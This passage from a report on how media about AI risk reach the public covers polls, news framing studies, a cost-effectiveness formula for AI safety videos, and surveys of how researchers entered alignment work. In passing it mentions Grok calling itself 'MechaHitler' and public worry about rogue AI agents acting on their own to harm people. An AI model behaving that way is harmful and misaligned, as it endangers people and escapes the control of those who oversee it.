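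Graves-Sandriman has proposed four shared categories for news about emerging technologies: how writers conceive of a technology, how new it seems, what using it is like and how they evaluate it. Using the same categories would make studies easier to compare. To test the distraction hypothesis, researchers would also need separate categories for biased decisions and loss of control, and would have to apply them to the same outlets before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. The newest articles in the six-country study date from October 2024, so it doesn't include coverage of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or of the AI Security Institute's 2026 test.

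### Podcasts and books

All of these studies count written news, and none covers podcasts or popular books. Nguyen and Hekman cite one study that looked beyond the news. In it, Stephen Cave, the researcher from the Radiolab episode, and Kanta Dihal examined fictional and non-fictional texts about AI. They found four pairs of recurring hopes and fears, including the hope of dominance and the fear of an uprising, but did not measure how often each appears in the news.

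Counting the subjects that podcasts cover would take a different method. A newspaper article usually has one main subject, but Ezra Klein's interview with Brian Christian covered inequality, regulation, company profits and the fate of humanity. A researcher who recorded only whether each subject came up would mark nearly all of them as present, so measuring the minutes spent on each would make more sense. Researchers would also need audience figures, because otherwise a programme with a few hundred listeners would count as much as one with millions.

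## How readers and listeners come to alignment research

Audience figures exist for a few popular accounts. In 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a video about *AI 2027*, a forecast told as a story in which AI may destroy humanity, and by December the video had 8.9 million views. Watching a video is only an early step towards a career in alignment research. A viewer also has to accept that the problem is real, look for more information and change jobs. Others never change jobs but write to a politician or join a campaign. Polls measure acceptance fairly well and subscriber counts are available for channels, but the evidence on career changes comes mostly from small surveys of people who were already in the field or close to it.

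### Hearing about the models

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the UK in late 2024. Ninety per cent had heard of police facial recognition, and 61% had heard of large language models. Only 24% had heard of AI that predicts loan repayment, and only 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits. The benefits question was about eligibility rather than fraud, but the low figure suggests that years of reporting on welfare models had reached few people.

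Even so, 59% were concerned about this use of AI, up from 44% two years earlier. Even if all of the 18% who had heard of it were concerned, they would make up less than a third of that 59%, so most of the concerned people were probably reacting to the researchers' description rather than to the news.

There is less evidence about who has heard of alignment. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* cites Vael Gates's interviews with nearly 100 AI researchers, only 39% of whom had heard of it. The interviews date from around 2022, and the share is probably much higher now. But if most of these researchers did not know the term two years after *The Alignment Problem* came out, few members of the public are likely to have known it.

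### How many people worry, and about what

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans much the same question about AI every year since 2021. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that in June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 9% were more excited. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became popular. The surveys began too late to show whether *Machine Bias* or *Weapons of Math Destruction* affected public opinion.

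Other pollsters get similar results with different questions. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. He left out polls of people who sign up to answer surveys, because such samples can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, while Pew got 3% when it asked people it had recruited at random.

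The wording of a poll question matters more when the subject is extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". In early 2025 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked roughly 5,600 American adults how much they worried about AI's impact on their lives and society, and 37% answered "only a little bit" and 19% "not at all". News from the following 18 months may explain some of the difference, but someone can also easily be concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up and hardly think about it otherwise.

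A summer of warnings about rogue AI agents seems to have had little effect on what Americans expect from AI in everyday life. In March 2026, 55% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In September, the figure was 53%.

Pew also asked about particular risks in 2024, in separate surveys of the public and of AI experts. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* gives the shares who were extremely or very concerned about each:

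| Risk | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Lost jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |

Concern about bias is about as common as concern about jobs, and it is the only one of these risks on which the public and the experts agree exactly. The public is also sceptical of models that make decisions about people. Only 10% thought AI would make better parole decisions than the people who make them now, the lowest figure for any task Pew asked about.

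Pew's list did not include loss of control, so it cannot show whether more people fear biased models or uncontrollable ones. Quinnipiac came closer by asking people to choose between two dangers. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because people who told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about human misuse could also worry about AI acting on its own.

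The economy is the main concern about AI in Britain. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that seven in ten people worry about AI's economic impact and one in five expect civil unrest.

The size of the partisan gap in American views of AI depends on the question. In Pew's June survey, according to Roser, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a much wider gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious. Part of the difference could come from YouGov's use of an opt-in panel, but Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) also found a wide gap in a random sample, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI was developing too quickly.

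### What a million views are worth

Donors who pay for popular videos would like to know what they get for their money. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, proposed a unit for this, the quality-adjusted viewer-minute:

**Adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm**

- Qa is the quality of the audience. It is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or a better chance of joining the field.
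- Qf is fidelity, meaning how much a minute gets across compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, a YouTuber who explains AI safety.
- Qm is the fit of the message. It runs from −1, for the opposite of what the evaluator wants people to hear, to 1, for exactly that.

Suppose a 30-minute video gets a million views, and people watch 30% of it on average. That makes 1,000,000 × 30 × 0.3 = 9 million viewer-minutes. Multiplying by scores of 1 for audience, 0.5 for fidelity and 0.8 for fit gives 3.6 million adjusted minutes. If the video cost $20,000, it would deliver 180 adjusted minutes per dollar.

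Abramovitch and Chen estimate that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. They count a creator's unpaid time as a cost and subtract income from advertising and sponsors. For comparison, they calculate that paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8. Neither of these figures is adjusted for quality or includes the cost of making a video, so the gap between them and the estimate for good channels is hard to interpret.

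AI Species and The Cognitive Revolution, two channels that earn money from their audiences, ranked near the top, along with well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Long podcasts and short clips generally did worse, although The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast. Rational Animations had the most views of any channel on the list but ranked eighth because it had spent about $4.4 million.

The order is not very reliable, because several of the creators disputed their figures by margins that could easily change it. When the analysis appeared on a forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, objected that it had understated his viewing time by a factor of ten. Miles calculated that it had overstated his funding and left out most of his viewers, so that his videos were 12 to 15 times as cost-effective as estimated. The cost estimate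 may have included income he gave up to make the videos, in which case they were closer to four times as cost-effective as estimated.

The ranking also depends on treating every minute as equally valuable. Michael Dickens, another commenter, thought the hundredth minute someone watches matters far less than the first. He re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, which put Trazzi's clips first with 217. The next channel had 36, and Miles had 7. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a video of a minute or less. Neither had data on what viewers did afterwards.

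The factor for the message also limits the measure, because its value depends on the evaluator's goal. An evaluator who wants more alignment researchers might give a documentary about COMPAS a fit of 0.2, while a civil rights group might give the same documentary 1 and a film about extinction 0. They would value the same minutes differently, and both would be using the formula correctly. The formula can help a donor with a settled goal compare videos, but it cannot show which account of AI risk does the most good.

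### From watching to acting

Many commenters objected that viewer-minutes don't measure impact. One compared using them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out rather than the malaria cases the nets prevent.

*Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (Trazzi, 2025) proposes counting the actions viewers take. Its example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives about AI and pointed them to a tool that let them do so in seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, a rate of at least 2.5%. Based on conversations with the people involved, Trazzi believes that a Rational Animations video with 1.4 million views, which linked to the same tool, produced far fewer emails. He attributes the difference to Siliconversations devoting its whole video to the request.

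Trazzi is one of the creators in the ranking, so he has a stake in how people measure videos, but his point seems right. He acknowledges that counting emails favours videos that ask for something quick, while a video that starts a career change may show no result for years.

The Existential Risk Observatory gets warnings about AI into newspapers. Its founder reported in the same forum discussion that 22% of the people the group surveyed came to see AI as an existential risk after reading or watching its material, and still did later. He applied such rates to newspapers' audiences and estimated that the group had persuaded about 1.8 million people. That total is much weaker evidence than the 22%, because he based it mostly on circulation, which he thinks may overstate readership, and because people may read an article more carefully in a survey than when leafing through a newspaper.

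80,000 Hours has published unusually full figures for its first two long videos. The second was about Elon Musk's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

| | *AI 2027* | MechaHitler |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |
| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |

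The charity had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first video. Each video brought in about two new subscribers for every hundred views, a rough sign of how many people wanted more. People watched for a little over nine minutes per view, which is long enough to follow a story but probably not an argument with many steps.

80,000 Hours thinks an hour spent watching its videos is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Viewers are less likely to be the people it hopes to recruit, and they probably pay less attention, but most of them would not have found the charity otherwise. On this estimate, the *AI 2027* video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of reading. The charity considers even $33 fairly cheap compared with its other programmes. It also admits that it lacks good data on who watches and whether they behave differently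 afterwards.

Polls suggest that many people would support political action on AI if someone else took it. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Labow reports that about eight in ten want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, but 39% trust neither party to handle AI well. Neither poll measured how many people would take action themselves.

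### What people in the field remember

In June and July 2022, the host of a technical podcast on alignment asked people how useful they had found 24 courses, books, podcasts and other resources, which is close to asking how they came to alignment research. He tried to hide his own role so that they would rate his podcast honestly. A fault in the form spoiled some entries, leaving 99 usable sets of ratings. Only 30 respondents were paid to do technical alignment research.

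Participants rated anything they had spent more than half an hour on. Both columns of the table use a scale from 0 to 4.

| Resource | Usefulness, all respondents | Paid researchers would recommend it to newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Robert Miles's videos | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 80,000 Hours Podcast | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| *Superintelligence* | 2.6 | 2.8 or lower |
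| *The Alignment Problem* | 2.5 or lower | 3.2 |

Respondents did not rate Christian's book among the most useful resources, but the researchers ranked it third among resources to give a beginner, which fits his description of its opening as an "on-ramp". With so few raters, its lead over the 80,000 Hours Podcast could be chance. Reach also matters, since AI Safety Camp got the best average rating but had an audience of at most 25 of the 99 people, compared with about 64 each for *Superintelligence* and the podcast.

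Ratings from people already interested in alignment cannot show how often a book brings someone into the field. Suppose that, of 100 researchers, 30 came to the field through a book with a million readers and 5 through a book with 10,000. The first book brought in six times as many researchers, but a reader of the second was nearly 17 times as likely to join. Calculating such a rate requires counting the readers who did not join as well.

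Two larger surveys covered how people first encountered a wider set of ideas. In 2020 the foundation Open Phil surveyed 217 people who were doing, or might do, work on humanity's long-term future, which includes AI safety. Personal contacts were the most common introduction, and only about 2% mentioned podcasts. The median age at introduction was 20, and the median year was 2015, before *Machine Bias* or *Weapons of Math Destruction* came out. The foundation's advisers had suggested people they noticed from 2017 onwards, often years after those people first got interested, so the survey provides almost no evidence about anyone who started with a book or podcast from 2020.

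Many safety researchers have come from effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, 17.9% of those who answered had first heard of the movement from someone they knew, 15.8% from 80,000 Hours and 12.7% from a book, article or blog post. Of the 136 people who named podcasts as their introduction, half credited Sam Harris's *Making Sense* and about seven credited *The Ezra Klein Show*. Many effective altruists work on global health or animal welfare, so these are routes into the movement rather than into alignment research.

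How researchers recruit respondents can affect these results. Almost a fifth of respondents to the 2024 survey reached it through 80,000 Hours. Without them, the share who first heard of the movement from the charity falls from 15.8% to 11.5%. An organiser of a 2021 survey on careers in AI safety estimated from the timing of the responses that half came from Miles's audience. That shows his viewers will fill in a form about working in the field, but another YouTuber's announcement could have produced a different sample.

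Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at social events in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers. He reports that all named Miles first, and that three people told him they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is the most direct evidence here that a popular account of AI risk changed anyone's career, but it rests on three people's recollections.

### Towards alignment or towards fairness work

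Stories about unfair court tools and welfare models may lead people to alignment research, to fairness work or to neither, and it is hard to tell which from surveys of the field. Of the 24 resources in the 2022 survey, only *The Alignment Problem* devotes a large part to such stories. The list did not include *Machine Bias*, *Weapons of Math Destruction* or *Automating Inequality*, so respondents could not rate them. In the 2024 survey, the books that people most often named as their introduction were books about doing good by the philosophers William MacAskill and Peter Singer. Someone who read about COMPAS and then joined a civil rights group would have had little reason to answer either survey.

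Rethink Priorities showed 2,818 Americans statements about AI and measured their agreement from −3 to +3. A statement of concern about problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy averaged 1.4, and one that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2. People who agreed with one tended to agree with the other. This is unlikely to be only because some people agree with almost anything in a survey, since those who agreed with the warnings tended to reject a statement in favour of speeding AI up. Another version of the first statement, which put bias and privacy ahead of more speculative risks, averaged only 1.0, so forcing people to choose made the message less popular.

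The same people often worry about both bias and catastrophe, but this does not show that one worry leads to the other. Both might come from a general distrust of technology companies, for example. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Apart from Christian's book, which goes on to discuss alignment, these stories suggest remedies that don't involve alignment research. A reader angry about a secret risk score can support a legal charity, ask for an audit or back a law on appeals. Most accounts of faulty decision models therefore probably lead mainly to fairness work, if they lead to any work at all, but nobody appears to have tested this.

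More precisely, no survey or experiment described here has measured:

- how many readers of *Machine Bias* or *The Alignment Problem*, or listeners to Klein's interview, went looking for more
- whether they then turned to fairness, alignment or both
- how many of them would have done so anyway

To measure the first steps toward alignment research, researchers could randomly assign people to read about COMPAS, loss of control or something unrelated, then offer them links to a course on fairness and a course on alignment. If 2% of one group and 4% of another would choose the alignment course, the experiment would need about 1,140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

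Career changes are much harder to study because they are rare. If a story raised the share of people who later joined the field from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the same test would need about 235,000 people in each group, and researchers would have to follow them for years. Using publication records would take less work. Roytburg and Miller have already sorted thousands of authors by whether they write about safety, ethics or both, and ordering each author's papers by date would show how many moved from one subject to the other. Researchers could then interview those who moved to find out whether a book, a podcast or a colleague had prompted them.
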